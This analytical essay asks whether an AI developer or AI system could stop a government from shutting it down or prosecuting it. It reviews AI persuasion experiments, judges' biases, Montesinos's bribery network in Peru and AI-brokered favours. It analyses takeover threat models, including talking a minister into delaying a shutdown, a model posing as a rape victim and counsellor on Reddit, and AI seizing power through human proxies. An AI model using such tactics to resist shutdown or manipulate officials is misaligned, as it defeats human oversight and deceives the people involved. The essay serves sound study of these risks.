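This evidence for the claim-count explanation is good but not conclusive. The researchers randomly assigned people to the slower AI, but slowing it down changed the length, the speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It is also unclear why claims persuade. Each one might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the point a particular person cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining it. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a participant would have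 had about 23 seconds to check each one. An AI that persuaded people this way would be relying on a weakness in how they judge arguments, which is closer to manipulation than to persuasion in the narrow sense.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had already linked persuasion to the number of claims a model makes. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. On average, each additional claim went with a gain of 0.3 percentage points. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Other methods that persuasion researchers recommend did less, and some, such as recasting the issue in the listener's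 moral terms, made the models less persuasive.

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 pp more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 pp, because OpenAI had changed the later version's *post-training*, the stage at which a developer shapes the behavior of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The researchers also did their own post-training. They taught a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, had the main model draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 to 9 pp, level with the older version of GPT-4o. Models that large companies had already post-trained gained only about 0.6 pp.

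If these trends hold, a developer with ten times its rivals' computing power would gain little persuasive advantage from that alone, and a government lawyer using a slightly older model could argue almost as well. A secret advance in post-training could give the developer a bigger edge. The debater study also raises the possibility that a company could decide which positions its models will argue for. A developer in conflict with the state might then refuse to let its models argue the state's side.

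The most persuasive settings were also the least accurate. When told to focus on facts, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining every feature that raised persuasion would have an effect of about 16 percentage points, or 26.5 points on people who disagreed at the start, and that around 30 percent of its claims would be false. The false claims do not appear to make the system more persuasive. When they told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people more. The inaccuracy is probably a by-product of making so many claims.

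Tailoring messages to the listener has helped little in experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) gave some models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some cases also details such as age and party, but this personalization added only 0.4 percentage points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In Hackenburg's study, by contrast, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word text. These tests of personalization all relied on limited information about strangers, so they do not show how persuasive an assistant could be after working with someone for a year.

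The two Hackenburg studies also don't show a steep rise in persuasiveness. The best model in the 2025 study, the newer version of GPT-4o, had an effect of nearly 12 percentage points, and the systems in the debater study, several of them a year newer, reached about 13. The comparison is loose because the studies used different issues and conversation lengths. Still, the gain is small for a period in which models became far better at mathematics and programming.

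### Votes, signatures and donations

Opinions about British policy may be easier to change than opinions about a presidential candidate. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could change opinions about candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. The participants were more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, according to the health-news site The Doctor Will See You Now.

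In the American conversations about policy, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Trump moved Harris's supporters 2.3 points toward him, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. The effect on Trump's supporters was about four times that of traditional ads tested in earlier presidential elections. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that factual arguments again worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities. Some of the AI's claims were wrong, even though the researchers had told it to be truthful. Nature Asia adds that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. That makes the results more impressive, but the shifts are still well below the roughly 10 percentage points common in the policy studies, probably because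 most Americans had made up their minds about both candidates long before.

Stopping a coercive measure requires an official to act or refrain from acting, so evidence about behavior is more relevant than evidence about opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects ranging from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. A conversation with an AI that argued for the petition raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

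The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but increased signing the least of the eight strategies compared. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. If officials resemble these participants, which nobody has tested, an AI would be most successful at getting those who already doubted an order to act on their doubts.

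The fourth experiment in the debater study measured donations to charity. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Linch thinks the claim is substantially overstated, since the sums were fractions of a pound. The participants were also giving away money they had just received.

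### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people from the debater study, and 2,782 of them rated the same policy stances again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later and found no lasting effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

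More of the effect remained in studies with shorter follow-ups. In Hackenburg's 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third remained after more than a month, according to a summary of the paper. If the effect kept fading at the rate of that first month, it would be too small to measure after ten months (0.4¹⁰ is about 0.0001). The small effect that did remain after ten months suggests that most of the loss comes early and a little of the change lasts, though the studies used different models and issues. An influencer who only had to affect a decision within a few days would lose much less of the effect.

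Part of the effect remained after ten months, which is also evidence against a common suspicion about survey experiments, that participants merely give the answer they think the researchers want. People would be unlikely to keep doing that for so long.

Some changes in belief last longer. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent, and the reduction was still there two months later. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a newer study that tested whether this works while a theory is still taking shape. Soon after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024, and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, researchers recruited 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about these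 events. Some talked to a chatbot about their theory, some read a sheet of 15 sourced facts, and others discussed cats and dogs with an AI. The researchers conclude that a chatbot can counter such theories even when little is known yet, and that a single conversation might make people less open to later ones. Conspiracy theories may be a favorable case for lasting persuasion, because the evidence is on the AI's side. In most policy disputes, people who change their minds soon hear reasonable arguments for changing them back.

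### The missing effects outside the laboratory

Tadepalli looked for signs that political campaigns were winning elections with AI in the American midterms of November 2026 and found none, even if AI systems can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that and lost badly, and in key races the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Foreign propaganda has done no better. In its first report on groups using ChatGPT for covert influence campaigns, in 2024, OpenAI rated five operations on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, and none scored above 2. Several of the operations were getting no replies to their posts, so they had ChatGPT write some.

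Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The failure of an ad with AI-generated pictures is little evidence of how persuasive AI is in conversation, where it does best. Polls can differ from election results for many reasons, and they would already reflect a shift in opinion that began early in a campaign. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and the first five it reported used much older models.

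The figures on campaign texting are more useful because they come from actual conversations between AI systems and voters. CBS News followed Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, whose campaign had a chatbot text 23,000 people. About 400 of them, or 1.7 percent, had a conversation with it. If all 400 had moved by 13 percentage points, as in the debater study, the average shift across all 23,000 would have been about 0.2 percentage points. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent over 3 million texts and got about 35,000 conversations, a rate of just over 1 percent. One of its partners says that 10 to 20 percent of the people who reply stay for at least an hour. That last figure is the firm's description of its own work, although Tadepalli treats it as a result from the Parsi campaign.

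Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, explains the gap in much the same way. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI makes the argument almost free, but a campaign still has to pay to find people who will listen. Hackenburg and his colleagues largely agree, noting that their participants were a captive audience and that differences in how many people see a message usually matter more than differences in how persuasive it is.

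Attention is much less of an obstacle when the target has to read the message, as a judge has to read a legal brief. Even then, Tadepalli's objection could apply that people who volunteer for such a study probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, and that they tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source. The modest shifts among American voters fit that explanation. The debater study fits it less well, since the AI's lead was largest among people who disagreed with it, but people can disagree with a policy without caring much about it.

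Linch weighs the same evidence and places current AI between the median person and the median professional, such as a salesperson selling or a diplomat negotiating. This estimate is lower than the debater study suggests, and Linch admits to relying more on a general impression of AI's effects in the world than on the experiments. Much of the difference comes from Linch's broader definition of persuasion, which includes deception, building relationships, spreading ideologies and competing for attention. An AI could be the best in the world at 14-minute text conversations and still be mediocre at most of these. No experiment has yet shown that AI is superhuman by this broader standard, which is close to what *superhuman persuasion* usually means.

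### Whether experiments understate what AI can do

Experiments may also understate how persuasive AI is. Researchers generally cannot let a model threaten people, impersonate someone or spend months winning a stranger's trust, and by the time they publish, developers have released newer models. Linch calls this *under-elicitation*, meaning that a test fails to bring out everything a system could do, and cites two GPT-4o results from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In OpenAI's test, contractors compared the model's arguments with those of the forum's users, and GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile. Researchers in Zurich later had the model argue on the forum itself, under anonymous accounts and without telling anyone, and it reached the 98th percentile of real users at changing people's minds.

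On Reddit, the model posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. Linch considers the study unethical but thinks the lying makes it more realistic, because anyone using AI to seize power would also lie.

The two percentiles measure different things, however. OpenAI's contractors judged the quality of written arguments, while the Reddit figure depends on whether people changed their minds, so the gap between 78 and 98 is not a reliable measure of how much laboratory tests leave out. The lies may explain part of the gap. Inventing facts did not help the model in Hackenburg's 2025 study, but a false life story gives the speaker an authority that a list of facts does not, and it works best among anonymous strangers who cannot check it. The forum's users had also come there to be argued with,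 so the experiment bypassed the obstacle that Simon and Tadepalli consider decisive, which is getting people to listen.

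## Whether officials, police and judges could be talked out of acting

The people in the persuasion experiments agreed to a conversation, but a prosecutor can refuse to talk to a developer's AI. Premise 2 is about enforcers like her, so the results from volunteers support it only if they also hold for enforcers. A few experiments on legislators and judges, none of which used a modern chatbot, suggest that training and legal duties protect people against some kinds of influence but do little against others.

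### How enforcers differ from volunteers

An enforcer may refuse to listen. A police officer can hang up, and a judge, who has to read what the parties file, can decide how much weight it deserves. Persuasion may also have limited effect on people who do listen. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that the researchers behind one of the largest persuasion studies suspect people will change their beliefs only so far.

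An enforcer usually knows what the speaker wants, but knowing this may protect her less than one would expect, since it did not fully protect voters in the election experiments. Still, an official who hears from a company she is investigating has much better reason to be suspicious than voters talking to a chatbot that researchers had set up. Gizmodo's *Chatbots show promise in swaying voters, researchers find* points out that chatbots outside the laboratory may have hidden instructions, so an official who consulted one might not know that it favored a side.

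Even if an AI changed an official's opinion, she might not act on it. Changes in opinion poorly predicted behavior in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the gap between opinion and behavior could be wider in a government office. A marshal who thinks closing a data center is foolish will usually still close it, because a court has ordered it and his supervisor expects a report. An official might also stall a measure she agrees with if delay seemed safer for her career.

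Volunteers in persuasion experiments hear one side and risk nothing, whereas enforcers usually also hear from the developer's opponents and can lose their jobs for refusing to act. But they can also lose their jobs for acting. An official who wrongly shuts down a service that hospitals rely on will be in trouble by the next morning, but her failure to issue a necessary order may go unnoticed for years. The threat of punishment therefore best protects the state against persuasion when someone has already issued a clear order with a deadline. It gives much less protection while an official is still deciding whether to issue one.

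### Letters to American legislators

The closest thing to a field test on officials took place in 2020. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University describe it in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Their students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on these letters and had it write more. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and compared the reply rates.

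Legislators answered the AI's letters almost as often as the students', with an overall gap of 2 percent. Response rates were nearly identical on gun control and health care, but the rate for the AI's letters was about 4 percent lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

A reply is weak evidence of persuasion, since a legislator's office can answer a letter without changing its mind. Kreps and Kriner used replies to measure whether the letters seemed credible, and found that most did. Credible letters could still matter before a coercive measure exists, while legislators are deciding which problems deserve a hearing or a new law. In The Hill's *Lawmakers struggle to recognize AI-generated emails, study finds*, Kreps says other research has found that letters and emails influence the political agenda.

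The same work shows how officials might adapt. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million public comments on its plans for internet regulation, and only 6 percent were unique. The repetition made the organized campaigns easy to spot. A language model can make every comment different, but it can also make revealing mistakes. At least one legislator became suspicious of a letter from a "Rebecca Johnson" who said she was a single father. Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to pay less attention to the volume of their mail and more to polls and town meetings. A model from 2026 would make fewer revealing mistakes than GPT-3, but better fakes would also give officials more reason to stop trusting letters.

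### What moves judges

The experiments on judges are closer to a coercive decision, although nobody argued with the judges. Andrew Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, and the law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether an irrelevant number or fact changes a ruling. Their *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of reasoning, such as *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an event was predictable once it has happened. All five affected the judges' decisions, though the judges seemed somewhat less prone than laypeople to two of them.

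*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested whether judges could disregard information they were legally required to disregard. The researchers gave judges at judicial conferences short hypothetical cases, and only some of the judges received versions containing such information. In one case, the judges had to set pain and suffering damages for a 31-year-old teacher who had lost his right arm when a truck hit him. Some also read that his lawyer had named a figure in failed settlement talks, along with a reminder that such talks are not evidence. In another case, a freelancer claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. Some judges also read part of a taped conversation in which he admitted to a lawyer that he had never asked for one.

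| What the judges had to ignore | Decision | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Settlement demand of $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Confidential talk with a lawyer | Ruled for the freelancer | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Facts prosecutors had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
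| What a police search had turned up | Found grounds for the search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

For the lawyer's conversation, the prosecutors' promise and the confession, the last column covers only judges who had themselves excluded the information. Several judges wrote on the form that they would withdraw from the case after hearing the tape, and one added a box marked "recuse self" and ticked it.

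The results of the search and the confession made no clear difference to the judges' rulings, which surprised the researchers. The samples were small, and the search experiment, with fewer than 50 judges in each group, had only about a 57 percent chance of detecting a 20-point effect. But the contrast with the damages awards is striking, and Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may have firm habits for answering common questions, such as whether a smell of drugs justifies searching a car. If so, judges are easier to influence when they have to choose a figure than when they can apply a familiar rule.

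Later work found the same weakness in judges' numeric decisions. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) tested more than 600 trial judges in three countries. The judges gave shorter sentences when setting them in months instead of years, and awarded more compensation when they knew that the law capped it. Even a plaintiff's remark about an award on a "court TV show" influenced the judges. The article reviews earlier research suggesting that experience and having to explain a decision both weaken such effects, though experience, at least, does not remove them.

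Judges are evidently open to influences they know they should ignore, but that is far from being able to produce a particular ruling. Although the tape was damning and directly relevant, it lowered the share of judges who ruled for the freelancer by only 26 percentage points, so it changed the outcome for roughly one judge in four. Someone who had to win over one named judge would probably have failed.

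*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that judges in one study followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. That figure overstates the tool's influence, because the judges would have made many of the same decisions without it. Several other studies in the review found that people often override such recommendations, though not always wisely. In a sample of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they noticed warning signs in the charges. Others did worse and were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

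No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether a conversational AI can talk a judge or an official out of a decision. Any figure for how well this would work is a guess based on studies that used volunteers, letters or hypothetical cases.

### A judge, a police team and a minister

An American judge who is asked to shut down a data center immediately must consider whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires. The developer may only need to change her mind about one of these. However, its opponents see everything it files and can respond. Rules of judicial conduct generally forbid her to discuss the case privately with one side, which rules out the kind of conversation in which AI does best. She also has to give reasons, which her clerks and an appeal court can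 check. Courts limit the length of briefs as well, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI lost its lead over trained debaters when it was limited to a human's length and pace.

A judge is more exposed when weighing the harm to each side, because this requires estimates of cost and risk, and judges were unreliable with figures in the experiments. Judges are also exposed in emergencies, when a federal court can grant a temporary restraining order after hearing only one side. A developer could ask for such an order, which normally lasts up to 14 days, to block an agency's shutdown order. Appeals correct fewer mistakes than one might hope. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count showing that appeal courts reversed only 30 federal trial verdicts for errors about evidence in 1990, when federal courts were holding about 20,000 trials a year. Even so, an AI that won in court would mostly have won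 by arguing better in the open, and the state could reply with its own AI.

A police team with a signed warrant has far less to decide. The officers don't have to believe that the executive they are arresting is guilty or that AI is dangerous, so arguments about either are irrelevant. To stop them, someone would have to convince them that the warrant was invalid, that a court had withdrawn it or that serving it now would endanger people. They can check most of this with one call to a supervisor or the court. Even if one officer is persuaded, colleagues who heard the same claim may not believe it, and the chief can send somebody else.

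Prisons offer a rough comparison. Inmates have strong reasons to talk their way out and years in which to try, yet very few succeed. In 2015, two murderers escaped from a New York prison using tools smuggled in by a civilian worker who had grown close to them over many months. She was also supposed to drive the getaway car, but lost her nerve and never came. A persuader would have only minutes with police at a front door. The soldiers in Seoul hesitated within hours, but their orders gave them good reason to doubt that they were acting legally.

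A minister is easier to talk out of acting if she has to decide alone and quickly. Her officials might tell her at nine in the evening that a dangerous training run will finish by morning, and ask her to order the utility to cut the power. The developer says that its own tests show no danger and that a sudden cut would damage hospital systems. It only has to persuade her that the decision can wait until morning, which is much easier than convincing her that it is right. Waiting may even seem prudent to her. Her technical staff, the intelligence services, the hospitals or a rival developer could contradict the company, but only if she reaches them in time.

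Wistrich and colleagues note that people rely most on mental shortcuts when they have to process complicated information quickly, and that judges can sometimes protect themselves by taking longer to decide. If the minister takes longer, the developer gets the delay it wants. Time pressure also hampers the developer, which has only a few hours to reach her, and she may not take its call. She may also trust officials she has worked with for years over a company with an obvious interest. Even so, she is the easiest of the three to stop by raising a doubt that nobody has time to resolve.

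### One decision or a standing power

The minister's change of mind would only have to last one night, so the state would not benefit from such effects fading over months. Brief influence can have permanent results if the decision is final. For example, an American prosecutor generally cannot retry a defendant whom a jury has acquitted, and a president cannot easily take back a pardon.

Most coercive powers, by contrast, remain available after officials decline to use them, so an influencer has to succeed again and again to prevent their use. A prosecutor who decides in March not to charge a company's executives can change her mind in September, because federal law usually allows five years to bring charges. An agency that declines to restrict a developer's chips this week can restrict them next week.

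Persuasion that usually works can still fail over several months. Suppose that officials review the case every week, and that AI persuasion stops them from acting 90 percent of the time. The chance that they still haven't acted after 26 weeks is 0.9²⁶, or about 6 percent. This calculation understates the influencer's chances because it treats each review as a fresh decision, when officials who have said no once often treat the matter as closed. The influencer could also keep talking to them. But over six months, the developer's opponents would keep talking to them too, new officials would arrive, and each further approach would give investigators another chance to notice a pattern. A single conversation whose effect wears off could plausibly make officials miss a deadline, but it is unlikely to stop a government from using coercion later.

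### Historical leaders, biased advisers and the limits of words

None of this evidence comes from systems far more capable than today's, so people who expect such systems to overpower institutions tend to argue from history. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum essay, responds to a friend's view that there is mostly "an efficient market for power", in which people adapt to new tricks and push back. The essay argues that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained control of whole countries, so a superintelligent AI could do the same through human proxies. The AI could support many ambitious people at once and then concentrate on those who made progress. The essay grants that luck matters and that Lenin failed for years before war gave him his chance, but it argues that an AI could wait too, and that mass unemployment caused by AI might provide a similar opportunity.

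These examples show that institutions sometimes fail. They are weak evidence that anyone could reliably do the same, because the essay looks at people who succeeded and, by its own account, most people with similar ambitions fail. All three men also had armed supporters, so their careers do not show what persuasion alone can achieve. They also needed years, while a shutdown order may take effect within days. Given years, an AI could help a sympathetic politician become minister instead of having to change a hostile minister's mind. The historical argument is therefore more relevant to who will hold office in ten years than to whether an official will carry out an order next week.

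The essay's present-day evidence is "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that some people develop while talking to chatbots. The essay argues that these cases prove current AI can already manipulate people into wrecking their own lives. They suggest that some people are very vulnerable, but, as the essay concedes, those people are probably more mentally ill than average. If one person in a thousand were that susceptible, a chatbot with a billion users would reach a million of them, but a particular judge would still have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being susceptible. The essay predicts that smarter models will affect more typical people too, which is possible but an extrapolation.

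It also suggests that the heads of AI companies would be easier to persuade than most people, because they tend to be optimistic about AI and to think well of what they have built. An AI that won them over would gain a powerful company's help, but the company would still have to deal with the police.

Several readers who commented on the essay doubted that persuasion is mainly a matter of finding the right words. One pointed out that evolution has shaped people to persuade each other but not to do advanced mathematics, so AI may surpass people in mathematics long before persuasion. Another observed that the cult leader Charles Manson used drugs and power games, which no argument can replace. Even much greater intelligence can also be useless without the means to apply it. The best chess program would lose to an ordinary club player if it started with half its pieces. An AI that can only send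 text to a police officer may be similarly limited, although one with a company behind it could also use lawyers, executives and money.

The way officials dealt with the flood of comments in 2017 somewhat supports the claim that societies adapt. But people adapt after they notice something, and usually after it has happened more than once. Adaptation therefore protects a government better against a long influence campaign than against a new kind of influence on one urgent decision.

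Another reply is that governments have always had biased advisers. Specialists tend to exaggerate the dangers in their own field, and some have political aims, yet democracies have survived them. On this view, AI advice would be a familiar problem unless AI systems became far better than people at persuading or making decisions, or events became so confusing that ministers had to follow the systems' advice without understanding it. The record of human advisers is evidence, but it comes from governments whose advisers disagreed with each other and whose ministers could usually follow the dispute. Both safeguards would weaken if every ministry relied on the same AI. Officials might then follow its recommendations because it was usually right, and its skill at persuasion would hardly matter.

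## Favors, bargains and dependence

A prosecutor who is certain that a case is strong may still drop it in return for a favor. Knowledge of the case and suspicion of the company, which help officials resist argument, therefore protect them less against favors. But favors usually leave evidence, the person who accepts one may not do what was agreed, and somebody else can offer more.

### A broker who knows what everyone wants

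People usually do what others want because they expect to gain from it. But two parties can't always strike a bargain on their own, since a developer may want a building permit from a mayor who wants nothing the developer has. A broker who knows what many people want can arrange a deal that includes others. Suppose the mayor wants a railway station, and a senator who could get the money for it wants jobs in his state. The developer can open an office in that state, the senator can get the station funded, and the mayor can grant the permit. All three are better off, and all three owe the broker something. A market maker in finance earns a living in a similar way, by buying from anyone who wants to sell, selling to anyone who wants to buy, and keeping the difference in price.

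Lyndon Johnson built his power in the US Senate in the 1950s by trading favors. Robert Caro's biography *Master of the Senate* describes how little formal authority the Democrats' leader had when Johnson took the job. His two predecessors had both lost their seats. Seniority largely decided who sat on which committee, so many senators had places that suited somebody else better. Johnson treated all 203 committee places as possible trades and talked senators into exchanging them. The senators got committees they preferred, and they knew Johnson could help them again or refuse to. He also traded in votes, campaign money and local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but traded with him anyway. He couldn't reward or punish everyone over everything, so he used his famous badgering to show which votes he really cared about.

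An AI system could broker deals among far more people than a human could. It could keep track of what thousands of officials, donors and companies want, search through combinations that no human broker would have time to consider, and solve some of their problems itself. Once it had a good record, people would bring it more problems, and it would learn more about those people each time. A capable AI could gain at least this much influence through honest bargaining, and any skill at deception would add to it.

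Each bargain can be sensible for the person who accepts it, while all of them together give the broker too much power. Suppose a broker offers ten officials a benefit worth 5 points each, and every acceptance strengthens the broker in a way that takes 1 point from each of the ten. Whatever the others do, an official who accepts ends up 4 points better off than if she had refused. But if all ten accept, each gains 5 points and loses 10. An official who foresees this can't prevent it by refusing, because she would lose the benefit and the other nine could still accept.

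Honest bargains may not be the easiest way to gain influence. Exaggerating a benefit is easier than providing one, and public health campaigns often fail even though they give people accurate information about their own interests. But a developer has to deal with the same regulators for years, and it would soon lose their trust if it lied to them.

Johnson's example fits legislators better than enforcers. Senators lawfully trade votes all the time, but a prosecutor who trades a criminal charge for a favor commits a crime, as does a judge who sells a ruling. Ministers, governors and agency heads can legitimately bargain over more, because balancing interests is part of their job. A minister could agree to postpone a shutdown in exchange for independent inspections, and the public might be better off. The broker also has to offer something the official will accept, and a minister who believes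 that a training run could kill people won't let it continue in return for a favor such as a new railway station.

### What Montesinos paid in Peru

The best record of what it costs to buy off a state's checks and balances comes from Peru. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the national intelligence service there in the 1990s under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, politicians and the media while the country kept its constitution, elections and courts. He demanded receipts and had the meetings videotaped. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to get Fujimori a third term.

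| Whom Montesinos paid | Typical monthly payment | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 in the higher courts | $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Television owners | $500,000 to $1.5 million at the largest channels | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly guesswork because the records are incomplete, but the gap between television and everything else is so large that better records would not close it. A congressman officially received about $4,500 a month in pay and the same amount for expenses, so Montesinos could double a politician's income for a small fraction of what he paid one channel.

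Television owners were richer than judges, which must explain some of the difference. McMillan and Zoido doubt that it explains all of it, because the channels were deep in debt. They point to how easily Montesinos could do without each person. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority, and Montesinos could choose from 69 opposition members. He bought twelve who changed party and five who stayed in their parties and informed on their colleagues. In the Supreme Court, three votes out of five were enough. If one congressman asked too much, Montesinos could find a cheaper one. But any popular channel he left out could harm him by itself, so he had to buy them all, and each owner could hold out for a high price.

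The other explanation is that television was worth more to him. Citizens will rise against a government only if they expect many others to do the same. People who see a scandal on the evening news know that many others have seen it too, which makes it easier for them to act together. On this account, controlling the courts was worth nothing to him unless he also controlled television, which was worth something on its own.

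This reasoning implies that buying inaction from enforcers would often be expensive. Montesinos mostly needed majorities, but a developer that wants a criminal case to disappear has to satisfy every prosecutor who could bring it, so each of them can hold out for a high price, as a channel owner could. Members of bodies that decide by majority vote, such as commissions and appeal panels, would each cost less. A developer would also look for a step that only one official can perform, because it would have just one person to pay, though that person could ask for a great deal.

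### How the deals held, and how they failed

No court would enforce a bribe, so Montesinos had to give people other reasons to keep their word. He paid in monthly installments and haggled, but not down to the lowest price they would accept, so they had something to lose by breaking the deal. Either side could also ruin the other by revealing the bribe. Montesinos's tapes of the payments made his threat credible, although releasing them would have ruined him too.

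Installments work less well when the relationship is about to end. An official who gets $10,000 a month and expects two more years of it stands to lose $240,000 by breaking the deal. In the last month, she stands to lose only $10,000. Installments are therefore better suited to keeping a coercive power unused over a long period than to stopping a single imminent decision. With a single decision, one side has to go first and risk being cheated, because the official could take the money and still issue the order, or the developer could get its delay and then refuse to pay.

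Montesinos could punish people too. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, later said he had turned down $19 million. When his channel reported on torture and on Montesinos's income, the government took away his citizenship, and foreigners couldn't legally own a channel. A compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders. This silenced the channel but set off demonstrations in Lima, and the US House of Representatives condemned Peru for interfering with the press.

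Montesinos did not buy Channel N, a cable television channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. It belonged to the newspaper *El Comercio*, whose owners valued their reputation highly and might have refused him. In September 2000, two opposition congressmen obtained a tape that Montesinos's bookkeeper had stolen from his office. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos told the owners of the channels he had bought to play it down, adding, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you." Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, activists set up large screens in the streets for people without cable, and eventually the bought channels broadcast it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. About 1,600 Peruvians later faced criminal charges.

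Exposure does not always bring down a government. In Ukraine, also in 2000, an opposition politician released recordings that a bodyguard had secretly made of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to manipulate the vote. Thousands of people protested, but Kuchma waited until they went home. In Peru, the economy was already weak when the Kouri tape appeared, and people had taken to the streets because the government had so blatantly rigged the recent election. A video of a man counting out cash is also harder to explain away than a written accusation.

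Montesinos controlled military promotions, spied on his enemies and drew on a secret budget, advantages that no company has. Peru is therefore better evidence of how a government can disable the checks on itself than of how an outsider could disable a government.

AI would make some of Montesinos's work much easier. He tapped telephones and watched hidden-camera footage on 25 screens to find out what people wanted and whether they were keeping their promises, and he did much of the bargaining in person. A capable AI system could find possible deals in ordinary correspondence, keep track of thousands of promises and negotiate all day. It could also replace the bookkeeper, removing the kind of insider who brought him down, although AI systems usually keep logs, which investigators could seize.

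But everyone who accepts a favor would still be a witness. If each recipient independently had a 2 percent chance of exposing the scheme in a given year, a scheme with 17 recipients would have about a 71 percent chance (0.98¹⁷) of staying secret that year, and one with 100 recipients would have about a 13 percent chance. Montesinos's much larger network lasted for years, so its members' rate of exposure must have been far lower, probably because he controlled most of the places where a witness could have spoken. A developer would face a press that it doesn't own and prosecutors who can offer lighter sentences to people who talk, as Peruvian prosecutors did after Fujimori fell.

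### Jobs for former officials

The benefits that AI companies are known to provide are mostly lawful and can go to an official personally, to a party or campaign, or to the state. The most obvious lawful personal benefit is a well-paid job after leaving government. Nobody has to promise it. If an official thinks she has a one-in-twenty chance of a job that would earn her an extra million dollars, that chance is worth $50,000 to her, and she may not want to spoil it.

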